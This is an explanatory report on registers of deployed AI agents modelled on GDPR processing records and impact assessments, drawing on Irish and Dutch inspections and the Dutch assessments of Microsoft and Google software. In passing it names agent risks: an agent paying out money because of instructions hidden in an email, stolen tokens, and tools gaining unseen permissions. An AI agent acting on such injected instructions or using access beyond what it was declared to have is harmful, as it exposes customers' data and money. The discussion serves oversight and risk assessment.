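# Inventories of deployed AI agents modeled on data protection processing records

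## Agent inventories and the two legal instruments they copy

An agent inventory is a register with one entry for each AI agent that an organisation runs. Each entry lists at least what the agent reads, which tools it calls and where it sends data. The idea borrows from *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, Article 30 has required organisations to keep an internal record of how they use personal data, and Article 35 has required them to assess the riskier uses in advance. Whether a similar duty would be worth having for agents depends largely on what these duties have achieved, because a company can keep a complete record without changing what it does.

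### Agents, tools and permissions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools. An online furniture shop, for example, might use one for refunds. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the email, looks up the order in the shop's database, instructs the payment company to return €60 and sends the customer a reply. Each request to another program (the database, the payment service, the mail server) is a tool call. The model usually runs on an outside company's computers, so the text of the customer's email goes there too. A full inventory entry for this agent would have to list that company as a recipient of data.

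An agent's declared permissions are the access to systems and data that the inventory lists for it. Its effective permissions are the access it can actually use through its credentials, its tools and other agents, and the two can differ. For example, the shop may have meant to open only the refunds mailbox, but if the employee who set up the agent ticked the box for all mailboxes, the agent can also read staff emails about sick leave. The credential in such a case is typically an access token, a string of characters that lets software use an account within set limits, called scopes. Many services accept a valid token without a password or any further check, so a thief can use a stolen token to get the same access as the agent.

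Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling external tools that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The owner of a tool runs a program called an MCP server, which makes the tool available to agents. The agent's software fetches a list of tools from the server, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each, and passes it to the model, which chooses among the tools during the task. If the payment company added a tool for changing a customer's bank details, and the token's scopes allowed it, the refund agent might have the tool the next time its software fetched the list, without anyone at the shop changing anything. The shop would need a runtime log, an automatic record of the agent's actions, to find out what the agent did.

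Supervisory authorities, the public bodies that enforce data protection law in each country, have started to look at this kind of access. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that connecting an agent to email or direct messages opens up some of the most private data about a person, and that the people who write to that person are likely to know nothing about the agent. Several technology companies had planned to train AI models on data that agents or similar tools would extract from private messages, and the Commission obtained commitments that they will not. Likewise, customers who write to the shop have no particular reason to think of an agent, or of the company behind its model.

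### The record of processing

The GDPR distinguishes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The furniture shop is a controller, and the company that runs the model for it would ordinarily be a processor. Both have to keep a record of processing, but the processor's is shorter.

| Item | Controller's record, Article 30(1) | Processor's record, Article 30(2) |
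|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | The controller, any joint controller, its representative and its data protection officer | The processor, each controller it works for, any representatives and the data protection officer |
| Purposes of the processing | Required | Not required |
| Categories of people and of personal data | Required | Not required |
| Categories of processing for each controller | Not required | Required |
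| Categories of recipients | Required, including recipients outside the EU | Not required |
| Transfers to other countries or international organisations | Required where they occur, naming the country or organisation; for certain exceptional transfers, also the safeguards | The same |
| Time limits for erasing each category of data | Where possible | Not required |
| General description of security measures | Where possible | Where possible |

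Most of this information describes categories. The shop may list "payment providers" as a recipient without naming one. The law also does not define how broad a single "processing activity" can be, so one entry for "customer service" could cover the refund agent, the telephone staff and a spreadsheet. There is no separate field for the software that does the work.

The record must be kept in writing, on paper or electronically. Article 30(4) requires the organisation to make it available to the supervisory authority on request. The organisation has no duty to file or publish the record, and Article 30 gives customers no right to see it. Article 30(5) exempts some organisations with fewer than 250 staff. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé* (2026) reported that the European Parliament voted in November 2026 to raise this threshold to 1,000, with exceptions. The Council still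 has to adopt the change formally, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

### The impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, goes much deeper, and the law requires it for fewer activities. The controller has to carry it out before the processing begins, wherever a type of processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35(1) mentions new technologies in particular. Article 35(3) then names three cases that always call for an assessment:

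- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- large-scale processing of criminal records or of special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

Each supervisory authority must also publish a list of other operations that need an assessment, and it may publish a list of operations that need none. For cases in between, the authorities use a set of warning signs. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, lists ten, including the scoring of people, sensitive data, large scale, the combining of datasets, vulnerable people and innovative uses of technology. As a rule of thumb, processing that shows two of these signs needs an assessment, and a controller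 that still sees no high risk should document its reasons. The refund agent is a fairly new use of technology, and the guide lists electronic communications and financial data as kinds of data that can increase risk. A cautious shop would probably write the assessment. Another shop might argue that a few dozen emails a week about broken lamps pose no high risk, but it would have to document that argument.

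Article 35(7) requires the assessment to contain at least four things. The controller must describe the planned operations and their purposes. It must assess whether they are necessary and proportionate, which for the shop would include whether the agent needs the whole mailbox. It must assess the risks to the people concerned, such as the agent sending one customer's address to another, or paying out money because a stranger hid instructions in an email. It must also set out measures against those risks, perhaps a limit on refunds or an employee who approves the larger ones. If the controller has a data protection officer, the staff member or contractor who advises it on this law, it must seek that person's advice. "Where appropriate", it must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives.

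The law prescribes no form for any of this, but in 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, drafted one, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). It has a field for the processing's internal name in the Article 30 record, so that readers can match the two documents. The controller also lists the stages of processing from collection to deletion, ideally with a diagram of the data flows, and marks each protective measure as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The form thus shows which measures are in place, but only by the controller's own account. Publishing the completed assessment is optional. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) makes clear that using the template is optional too, but after a public consultation that ran until 9 June, the national authorities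 are to adopt it either as their only standard or as a model for their own forms.

Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires the controller to review whether processing still follows the data protection impact assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. Article 30 requires an organisation to "maintain" its record of processing, but sets no interval or event that obliges it to check the contents. The Data Protection Commission says the risk can change with a new technology, a new purpose or a change in the systems that support the processing, and it passes on a recommendation to reassess every three years in any case. That interval is long for an AI agent, because its list of tools can change overnight.

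Article 36 adds prior consultation for the most serious cases. The controller must consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing if the assessment indicates that the risk would be high without protective measures. Read literally, that could cover nearly every assessment, since high risk is the reason for writing one. The Irish guide interprets the rule more narrowly, requiring consultation when a high risk remains and the controller has found no safeguard against it. The controller must send the authority the assessment without being asked, along with the purposes, the means and the planned safeguards. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen if the case is complex, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It may also use its enforcement powers, which include banning the processing.

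### Five things called a register

Proposals for agents use the word "register" for arrangements that have different authors and different readers.

An internal record, such as the one under Article 30, stays with the organisation that writes it. The organisation's own staff read it first, and an official may never read it.

Other registers go to an authority, which receives every entry whether or not it has a reason to look. European data protection used to work this way under the 1995 directive, which generally required controllers to notify the supervisory authority of their automated processing. The GDPR replaced the directive and dropped that general duty in favour of records that organisations keep themselves.

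Anyone can consult a public register. The GDPR creates a small one in Article 40(11), which requires the EDPB to collect all approved codes of conduct (data protection rules that industry associations draw up) and make them available to the public. An authority can also publish what organisations file with it, so that one register serves both officials and the public.

An identity register links an agent to the person or organisation responsible for it, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. If the refund agent started sending thousands of messages to a bank, the bank could use the register to find the shop, but it might not learn which mailboxes the agent reads.

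Last, a technical catalogue is a list that software reads to find tools or other agents and connect to them. A directory of MCP servers is an example. Errors in a catalogue tend to be noticed, because a connection to a wrong address fails. A catalogue describes which tools and agents are available, but it need not include who uses them, for what purpose or with whose data.

Evidence about one of these does not transfer easily to another. Evidence that residents can use a city's public list of algorithms, for example, is a poor guide to the effects of a confidential file in a company's legal department.

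### How a register could change behaviour

A register could plausibly change what an organisation does in three ways. People have argued for all three in connection with Article 30, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

To fill in an inventory, somebody has to ask each department what agents it runs. The answers may reveal an agent that a former employee set up, or a token with scopes that no task requires, and the organisation can then act on them. AK EUROPA, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argues that the existing data protection record likewise gives companies a clear picture of their own processing and helps them make the right decisions. Isabelle Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expects many organisations to keep at least partial records even where the law no longer requires them, because they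 value the visibility. These are expectations from people who know the field. Cases in which compiling a record led an organisation to switch something off or narrow a permission would support them. A comparison with similar organisations that compiled no record would be better still, since a firm with careful records may have been careful already. A count of completed forms reveals very little. For impact assessments, drafts would help, because a safeguard that is missing from the first version but present in the system at launch may have been added because of the assessment.

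The second route is through the regulator. A record shows an inspector where to start, and AK EUROPA warns that exemptions from the duty make enforcement harder. The best evidence would be inspections in which officials compared the record with the systems in use, found a discrepancy and saw the organisation correct its processing. For an agent, they would check the entry against its tokens and runtime logs. A fine for having no record is weaker evidence, because the organisation can comply by writing one without changing its processing. Inspections may also have a deterrent effect on organisations that are never inspected. To show that, a researcher would need to find that organisations more likely to be inspected treat data differently, beyond keeping tidier records.

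The third route is through outsiders. Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to certain uses of their data, but they can hardly object to an agent they have never heard of, which is the situation that worries the Irish authority. The Article 30 record helps them only indirectly. According to an EDPB comment on the plan to exempt more firms, the record supports other duties, such as transparency and people's rights over their data. For example, a shop that knows where its customers' emails go can tell a customer who asks. A public register would inform outsiders directly. Evidence of this route working would be a case in which someone learned of a system from its register entry and objected, and the organisation altered or withdrew the system for that reason. Visitor numbers would not establish this, nor would a scandal that a journalist uncovered from leaked documents and only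 later looked up in the register.

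## What inspections of Article 30 records found

Most organisations can produce an Article 30 record on request, but inspectors have often found the record vague, incomplete or years out of date. Regulators and auditors in Ireland and the Netherlands have described these faults in some detail. Their reports contain more about the records than about how organisations handle personal data, because checking a record against the systems it describes takes far more work than reading it.

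### The Irish sweep

Late in 2022 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked thirty public and private organisations to send it their Article 30 records within ten days. Some missed the deadline, perhaps because they had no record or because nobody knew who kept it. Those that met the deadline had time to tidy up neglected records first, so the records they sent may have looked better than they did before the request.

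The Data Protection Commission's *Records of Processing (Article 30) Guidance*, which followed in 2023, describes the faults in these records. Some organisations had listed their categories of personal data as "personal data", and others had described their security measures as "appropriate security". Both answers only repeat the terms of the law. If the furniture shop described its refund agent this way, an inspector could not tell whether the agent reads order numbers or staff emails about sick leave. Other records linked to internal files, but the links did not work when the Commission's staff tried them.

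Some records still relied on the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that had allowed European organisations to send personal data to participating companies in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020, about two years before the sweep. Such an entry doesn't show whether the organisation had adopted another legal safeguard and forgotten to update the record, or had gone on sending data without a valid safeguard, which would be much more serious for the people concerned.

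The better records were organised by function, with separate entries for areas such as personnel and marketing, which makes it harder to overlook an activity. Some also included information that Article 30 does not require, such as the legal basis for each use of data. The Commission wants staff from across the organisation to contribute. It warns that the work may become a box-ticking exercise if the data protection officer keeps the record alone. The same could easily happen with an agent inventory, since a data protection officer is unlikely to hear that someone in customer service has connected a new tool.

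The law firm MHC's *New DPC Guidance* states that many of the organisations did not comply, but the Commission published no failure rates, and its note does not give the number of records that cited the Privacy Shield. The Commission also did not compare the same organisations before and after the sweep or check their records against actual data flows. The detail in an entry therefore does not show whether it was accurate or whether the organisation handled its data carefully.

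### Dutch inspections and audits

The Dutch supervisory authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), began checking records less than two months after the GDPR took effect. PONT Data&Privacy's *AP launches investigation into privacy compliance by private sectors* (2018) described a random sample of 30 large organisations from ten sectors, including construction, travel, finance and healthcare. The AP was checking whether each organisation had a record and whether it contained the right information. It called such a record an important first step in showing that an organisation takes privacy seriously.

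The Dutch data protection authority did not need a complaint or suspicion to carry out the check. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA launches ex officio GDPR compliance investigation*, it focused on safeguards such as records, impact assessments and data protection officers, hoping to create "ripple effects" in the sectors it visited. The announcement mentions no plan to test whether the checks would deter violations in this way.

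*Onderzoek naar het register van verwerkingen* (Visser, 2019), a study for the Open State Foundation, which campaigns for open government data, covered 379 public organisations. It obtained 246 records from municipalities, provinces and municipal partnerships, many of them only after a formal freedom of information request. Some organisations refused because their record was unfinished, so the sample probably overstates how complete the records were across the whole group.

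Only 31% of the records had all the mandatory parts. Another 30% lacked only the controller's contact details, a fairly harmless omission in a municipality's own record. Some records had more serious gaps. Fifty-three, or about one in five, had no column for transfers outside the EU, nineteen had none for retention periods and twelve had none for recipients. Visser also reports that 63% of the records were incomplete, but the same study's breakdown by size puts large organisations at almost 80% complete and the others at around 60%. These figures cannot all be right, so the counts of missing columns are safer to use.

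The shortest record had 55 entries and the longest more than 1,400, with a median of 165.5. Larger municipalities tended to have longer records, as did those that used one software package. Since Dutch municipalities have broadly similar duties, much of the spread probably reflects how finely each one divided up its work. An agent inventory would face the same problem if the law did not define an agent. One organisation might list a single "customer service assistant" where another listed twelve separate agents.

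Auditdienst Rijk, the Dutch state's internal audit service, examined eleven ministries and twenty of their agencies for its *Rijksbreed AVG onderzoek* (2021). Every ministry had a central record with the fields the law requires. The auditors gained access to 4,341 entries, of which the ministries had formally adopted 55%. The rest were drafts or awaiting review.

The auditors read a selection of entries and found that many had missing or incorrect retention periods. Ministries often failed to record that they used a processor, and regularly listed organisations as processors when they were not. In an agent's entry, leaving out a processor could hide the company that runs the model. Only a few of the agencies had a procedure for keeping the record correct and up to date. One was the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which reviewed its entries periodically and reported changes to its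 data protection officer.

The audit also offers rare evidence of what organisations did in practice, as well as what they recorded. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data must generally inform the recipients of that data. A list of recipients is an obvious starting point. Yet most of the organisations had no procedure for informing recipients, and some did not know about the duty. The auditors called this worrying, because a recipient could go on making decisions about a person from data that the ministry had already corrected. Having a field for recipients had evidently not led these organisations to use it for this purpose.

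### Seven years at the Dutch tax administration

In *Verwerkingsregisters AVG en Wpg van Belastingdienst*, a letter of 17 September 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the Dutch tax administration's record had not met the requirements of Article 30 at any time since they took effect on 25 May 2018. Three projects to repair the record had failed, mainly for lack of staff and central direction, and a fourth was under way.

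The annex, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bevindingen en conclusies registers van verwerkingsactiviteiten Belastingdienst*, reconstructs the history from interviews with staff and the authority's own inspection of the record. The administration had a record in 2018, derived from its earlier impact assessments. A large group of employees could add entries, nobody was clearly responsible for maintaining them, and the contents soon lost coherence. Staff then disagreed about whether to organise the record by statutory task or by business process. A government audit in 2023 found the contents outdated, incomplete and inconsistent.

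Even small changes were slow. A director had to approve an entry, a coordinator had to register it, and the data protection officer had to check for the director's signature before accepting it. The software sent no reminder to the next person. The authority found entries that had spent two years in this process. With a similar procedure for an agent inventory, an organization might approve an entry long after the agent's tools had changed.

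For the fourth project, the administration started again with a spreadsheet of 26 columns and a list of 835 business processes. Coordinators in the directorates had supplied 667 entries by 1 May 2025. The share of complete entries rose from 3% in February to 37% on 1 July and 41% at the end of August. Incomplete entries lacked, for example, the purpose, the retention period or the categories of recipients. One coordinator had supplied nothing for certain directorates, partly because one directorate assumed it did not process personal data on its own account.

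Complete entries could still be wrong, because the central privacy team checked for duplicates, empty fields and errors of form but left the directorates to check whether the content was correct. The directorates' coordinators lacked the time to do this, and some parts of the organisation also lacked the knowledge. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore could not be certain that the entries were accurate, and it recommended spot checks.

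Results improved under this supervision. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior minister responsible for the tax administration, told parliament in February 2026 that the administration had largely achieved its goals for the record. In a second letter in April, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) reported that the administration had updated and checked the record, set a procedure for maintaining it and carried out the missing impact assessments. The authority still saw unclear responsibilities and weak direction in the privacy organisation, and set a deadline of 1 June 2027 for fixing them.

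This is fairly good evidence that a persistent regulator can get a better record, although the fourth project began before the authority examined the record in 2025, and the administration might have made some of the progress anyway. The missing impact assessments are another result of the wider effort. But neither letter mentions any use of personal data that the administration stopped or narrowed because of what it found while compiling the record.

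The February letter also describes a separate investigation into software that employees had built outside the normal IT process, often to meet an urgent need. The authority found too little control over whether these applications complied with data protection law, and asked for a central overview of them so that the administration could reduce their number. A record organised by business process does not necessarily provide this overview, because one process may use several local tools. Agents that employees set up for themselves would raise the same problem.

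### How organisations build their records

The tax administration's use of a spreadsheet is typical. *A Common Semantic Model of the GDPR Register of Processing Activities* (2021) reports that organisations most commonly keep their records in spreadsheets and other informal tools, and that regulators seem to encourage this by offering spreadsheet templates. The templates differ in their terms and level of detail, even though they all implement the same article. By default, a spreadsheet isn't connected to the systems it describes, so somebody has to notice each change and type it in. The paper proposes a common data model that would let software update the record automatically.

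Sirur, Nurse and Webb (2018), in *Are we there yet?*, interviewed twelve practitioners, nearly all of whom had worked directly on GDPR compliance. One of the main difficulties was mapping all of an organisation's complex data networks. People from large organisations and security-minded smaller firms said the effort had given them a firmer understanding of their position on data protection. Other small firms struggled with the basics, and some of their representatives could not say whether the law's broader ideas had brought any benefit.

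These answers give some support to the idea that an organisation learns from compiling an inventory. But they concern the GDPR as a whole, and they come from a small group whom the researchers reached partly through professional contacts. An organisation can also understand its data better without collecting less of it or closing an account that no longer needs access.

*Developing Records of Processing Activities in a Small Enterprise* (Jääger, 2018) describes how the record was built at one Estonian company. Jääger first mapped all the company's data under five headings: the company itself, clients, marketing and sales, products and services, and partners and contractors. Jääger then picked out the activities that involved personal data and described each in the record, adding several fields that Article 30 does not require, including the source of the data and the number of people concerned.

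The thesis presents the finished record as a basis for reviewing and perhaps reorganising the company's security measures. It dates from early May 2018, before the GDPR applied, so it could not cover that review. A second visit a year later would have been better evidence of the record's value than the record itself.

### Fines and orders

Failing to keep a record can lead to a fine in the lower of the GDPR's two tiers. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), this tier covers record-keeping, impact assessments and the notification of data breaches. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

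Early GDPR enforcement concentrated on provisions other than Article 30. *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020) counted 252 references to GDPR articles in 154 cases, most of them to the basic principles of data protection, the lawfulness of processing and information security. Authorities referred less often to more specific duties such as impact assessments. These counts may understate the role of records, since an inspector can use a record to find a security failure and then fine the organisation only for the failure. They may also omit cases in which the record was useless.

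The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had infringed Article 30 for more than seven years. It imposed no fine, but its letter set out recommendations and target dates. The authority said it would check in 2026 whether the record was complete and whether the administration had arrangements to keep it complete.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that fines had received more attention than any other topic in empirical research on the regulation. This is understandable, because researchers can often read fining decisions without an organisation's cooperation. To learn whether an organisation changed its data handling after an inspection, they would usually need access to its systems, preferably more than once.

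### Why studies of the whole GDPR cannot isolate Article 30

Economists have measured some changes in behaviour directly, including changes in how much data firms store. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) studied trackers, the third-party tools that collect data about visitors to a website. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the number of trackers at publishers subject to the GDPR with the change over the same period at a control group. The control group is used to estimate what would have happened without the law.

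The study divided the publishers in several ways because the GDPR also protects EU users of foreign websites. One division was by server location, with 3,488 observations for publishers inside the EU and 5,920 for publishers outside it. The study's main estimate was that the GDPR reduced trackers by about four per publisher. This is evidence of changed conduct, and the inspections of records provide little such evidence.

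The estimate does not show which part of the law was responsible, because the same publishers became subject to new rules on consent, transparency, records and fines all at once, on 25 May 2018. The estimate would be the same if every publisher had removed four trackers because it feared a fine for invalid consent, and none had ever opened its Article 30 record. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which compares website traffic before and after the law, counts an observation as treated "regardless of whether or how the website complied", so websites with excellent records are in the same group as websites with none.

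To isolate the effect of Article 30, a researcher would need to compare similar organisations that differed only in their duty to keep a record. The exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 staff does not provide this comparison, because firms on both sides of the threshold have had much the same duty. PONT Data&Privacy noted in 2018 that a smaller organisation still needs a record if it regularly processes personal data, and that data about its own employees are enough, which covers nearly every employer.

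The plan to raise the threshold to 1,000 staff could create a better comparison, depending on how widely its exceptions apply. Researchers could follow firms with 250 to 999 staff as they became exempt, and compare them with somewhat larger firms that still had to keep a record. If the newly exempt firms began to store more data or left more unused accounts open, that would suggest that keeping a record had limited these practices. Many might keep a record voluntarily, as Roccia expects, and the comparison would then understate the effect of keeping one.

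## What impact assessments changed in organisations

Dutch public bodies have used impact assessments to get Microsoft and Google to change contracts, settings and documentation. For most other organisations, researchers know a fair amount about how staff write assessments but very little about whether the assessments changed the systems.

### How organisations write their assessments

Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, surveyed people who had taken part in impact assessments. They recruited participants in March 2025 through professional associations, expert networks and social media, and received 29 usable answers. Data protection officers made up 38% of the respondents, and 62% of all respondents worked in organisations with at least 1,000 staff.

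About 90% of respondents write their assessments using a text template, and only two use specialised software. Almost half work in teams of two to four people. More than four-fifths of the teams include a data protection officer, an IT expert and a specialist in the activity, but only 17% include a representative of the people whose data are processed, and 14% include an outside processor.

Leaving out the processor would matter for a system like the refund agent, because the company that runs the model knows best what happens to a customer's email after it arrives. Most respondents (86%) ask processors for information, but only 38% involve outside parties in describing the processing. That may partly explain why 79% name the complexity of the processing as one of their main challenges. Lack of time came second, at 59%.

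Of the respondents, 59% review a finished assessment after a change to the process, 52% after a change to the IT system and 55% at least once a year. Only 24% do so after a security breach, and 7% never do. Hansen and colleagues point out that the 41% who do not review after a change to the process would, on a strict reading, be breaking the law. Only 7% publish their assessments, and another 41% share them with outsiders on request.

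That 7% represents two respondents. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 22% for the share that publishes, and from about 41% to 75% for the share that reviews after a change to the process. The respondents also had ties to privacy networks and chose to answer a survey on this subject, so they probably take more care over assessments than their peers do. The true share of organisations that never review could well be higher than 7%. The answers are enough to show that templates are common and publication is rare among such people, but too few to establish that complexity is a bigger obstacle than lack of time, or to compare sectors.

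More than half of the respondents rated their own assessments as good or very good, and only one rated them as poor. The researchers did not see the assessments and acknowledge that they learned nothing about what the results look like. A respondent could be satisfied with a thorough document that had no influence on the system.

Practitioners have doubts about the forms. Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023), in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, held focus groups with privacy professionals in January 2018, shortly before the GDPR applied, and again in November 2019. They concluded that manuals and templates are useful mainly for demonstrating compliance, and less useful for thinking about data protection or putting it into practice. Participants struggled most with estimating how likely a harm was. One data protection officer said the profession was still making "an educated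 guess". The second round had ten participants, six of them consultants, so the finding reflects informed opinion and does not measure how often templates fail. If the finding is right, the EDPB's new template will make assessments easier to compare but may not improve them.

### Benefits and obstacles in 45 studies

The wider research literature has much the same weakness. Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy impact assessments in the wild*, searched four databases and selected 45 studies of how organisations use such assessments. The review covers the GDPR's version as well as older and non-European ones, which are usually called privacy impact assessments.

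The reviewers grouped the reported benefits under thirteen themes. The most common was legal compliance and easier communication with regulators, which an organisation can achieve without altering a system. Other themes have more to do with conduct. An early assessment can reveal a problem while the design is still easy to change, make a project team justify the data it wants to collect, and show which manager is responsible for a given risk. The order reflects how many studies mention each theme, so it does not indicate which benefit is largest.

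The list of obstacles is longer, with seventeen themes. Some organisations assess a system only after settling its design and spending most of the money. Others complete the form and then ignore it. Even a careful assessment may have no effect if nobody checks whether the project team introduced the measures it promised.

Some assessors also face pressure over the wording. According to Iwaya and colleagues, one practitioner described clients who did not welcome recommendations, and tense final negotiations that left the text masking the main problems so that critics could make less use of it. Staff and consultants earn their living from the organisation they assess, which gives them a reason to go along with this. A published assessment with few serious risks therefore does not show by itself that the organisation changed its behaviour, because it may have edited the risks out instead of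 fixing them.

Thirty of the 45 studies contain original research, and only four of those use surveys. The rest use case studies, interviews and focus groups. The reviewers found that most of the qualitative studies did not properly describe how they collected and analysed their data, and some omitted even the number of participants. Seventeen of the 45 are at least partly accounts of the writer's own experience, including reports from Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone about their own practice. The most representative survey reached 17 of the 27 data protection authorities then in the EU, but it mainly collected their opinions.

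The studies also contradict one another on whether assessments work. Iwaya and colleagues conclude that the field needs stronger research designs, and they rank case studies and expert opinion below controlled comparisons. Their review is therefore a good guide to how an assessment might succeed or fail, but it does not estimate how often either happens.

### Dutch assessments of Microsoft Office and Google Workspace

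The best-documented effects come from the Netherlands, where assessors tested software, negotiated over the results and then retested it. SLM Rijk, a unit of the Ministry of Justice and Security, negotiates with large software suppliers for the central government. In 2018 it had the consultancy Privacy Company assess Microsoft Office. According to Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (2018), SLM's negotiations covered about 300,000 workstations.

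The assessment concerned diagnostic data, the data software sends its maker about how people use it. Rijksoverheid's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (2019) reports that Office did not meet all GDPR requirements, and that Microsoft agreed to an improvement plan before the government published the findings. SLM tested the most urgent changes in June 2019. By then the two sides had also agreed on new privacy terms. After three further assessments, Privacy Company found that Microsoft had dealt with the eight risks in Office through technical, organisational and contractual measures.

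Google took longer. Privacy Company completed its first assessment of Google's office software, now called Workspace, in June 2020. It reported that a first round of negotiations removed only two of the ten high risks. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, and SIVON, a similar organisation for schools, then asked the Dutch data protection authority for advice. Google later made concrete commitments on the other eight risks, with a timetable, according to a letter to parliament on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's website for official publications.

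Google delivered the last of the agreed measures for Workspace for Education on 9 June 2023, three years after the first assessment. OCW's *Informeren Tweede Kamer over resultaten DPIA Google Workspace for Education* (2023), a briefing for the education minister, reported that 3,000 primary schools, 500 secondary schools and one university used the software. They could keep using it. SURF and SIVON concluded that Google's efforts, including some it had yet to make, were enough that the risks were no longer high. The state's lawyer agreed, after advice that led to some tighter measures.

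One result was a new version of the Chrome browser and the Chromebook operating system, in which Google acts as a processor for schools. Schools still had to block access to Google's optional services centrally, and Privacy Company considered the high risks gone only for institutions that closely followed the manuals from SURF and SIVON. According to Privacy Company's *Verification research Google Workspace for Education*, the one known high risk left after a separate check of data transfers was video calls in which people discuss sensitive matters such as illness or faith.

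The retests also found problems that were not on the original list. *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise* (Nas and Terra, 2024) confirmed that the nine high risks in the version for government and business were gone or had become low, but it also described five new findings that could have led to high risks.

| New finding | Google's response | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
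| A new user saw survey questions about personalised advertising | No change; Google said it would not show commercial surveys in its core services | Warn employees not to answer surveys |
| Users were nudged to turn on writing aids based on machine learning, and Google's legal role was unclear | Committed to handle the data as a processor; off by default for European customers, though users can turn the aids on | Nothing further |
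| Google set a multi-purpose cookie at login without offering a choice | Stated that it does not use this cookie for advertising within Workspace; rewrote the cookie notice on a related page | Nothing further |
| The spelling checker sent Google text along with names or email addresses, for an unknown storage period | Published an explanation and gave the storage period as 30 days | Nothing further |
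| New European guidance pointed to high risks in scanning for images of child sexual abuse | Confirmed that it looks only for known images, without machine learning | Nothing further |

Nas and Terra count all five risks as mitigated. However, most of Google's responses explained what it did with the data or committed it to limits, and it is not clear that any of them reduced the amount of data it collected. An explanation can be a real improvement, since a customer cannot assess an undisclosed storage period. But a list of "mitigated" risks can make a product seem to have changed more than it has.

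### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, summarises and drafts text using an organisation's emails and documents. Of the products in the Dutch series, it is the closest to an AI agent. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) reported four high risks, which came mainly from Microsoft's lack of openness about how it processed personal data. As a result, people could not fully exercise their right to see their data, and organisations could not ensure the data were accurate and had too little control over the data Microsoft said it needed to run the service.

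SLM repeatedly invited Microsoft to propose solutions and suggested some of its own, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments by 18 December 2024. SLM advised that government organisations could not yet use Copilot lawfully, although limited pilots could continue. At least one customer, Eindhoven University of Technology, acted on the findings. It had fifty employees in a pilot, and *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot*, an article in its newspaper Cursor, reported that the university would not offer Copilot while the talks with Microsoft continued.

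SLM also started a broader assessment of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights, but stopped because the method did not suit a general-purpose AI system. Agents that employees use for whatever comes up may cause the same difficulty, because they have no fixed purpose to assess. An assessor can describe the risks of a narrower agent, such as one that handles refunds, fairly precisely.

Microsoft replied in a letter to SLM from its chief technology officer for office products, reproduced in Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Microsoft promised that by 4 April 2025 it would limit storage of personal data in diagnostic records to eighteen months, with exceptions for security and legal purposes. It would also describe the data in more detail and write a guide to help people read the results of a request for their own data. Its promises on accuracy were weaker. It would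 discuss an industry standard and investigate ways for customers to evaluate Copilot's output.

In September 2025, Privacy Company's reassessment, *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), listed two medium and nine low risks. The remaining medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and the length of time Microsoft stored diagnostic data. Microsoft had kept its most precise promise, but the assessors considered the eighteen-month limit it had chosen excessive. Several of Microsoft's measures were insufficient or could not yet be verified.

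SURF advised restraint. The low ratings applied only if each institution took the recommended measures, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing, writing a clear policy on generative AI and monitoring the quality of the work. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data, which would give the next assessment some evidence from actual use.

Another reassessment in May 2026 led to the same advice and found that the two medium risks remained. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gave Microsoft's account of the reassessment, which was that Copilot can comply with the GDPR on both points. Almost a year and a half after the first report, the assessors and Microsoft still disagreed about how long Microsoft should keep the data.

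An assessment of the product cannot reveal every problem in an organisation that uses it. Copilot relies on the organisation's existing file permissions. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note for Dutch municipalities, warns that organisations do not always restrict access to documents properly, and that Copilot can then search them. Suppose a municipality had left a folder of sick-leave letters open to all staff for years. Few employees might ever have found it, but Copilot could bring up its contents in response to an ordinary question. The vendor could not fix this, and the central assessors would not know about the folder. Each municipality therefore has to compare declared and effective permissions itself, and an agent inventory would be most useful for this part of the work.

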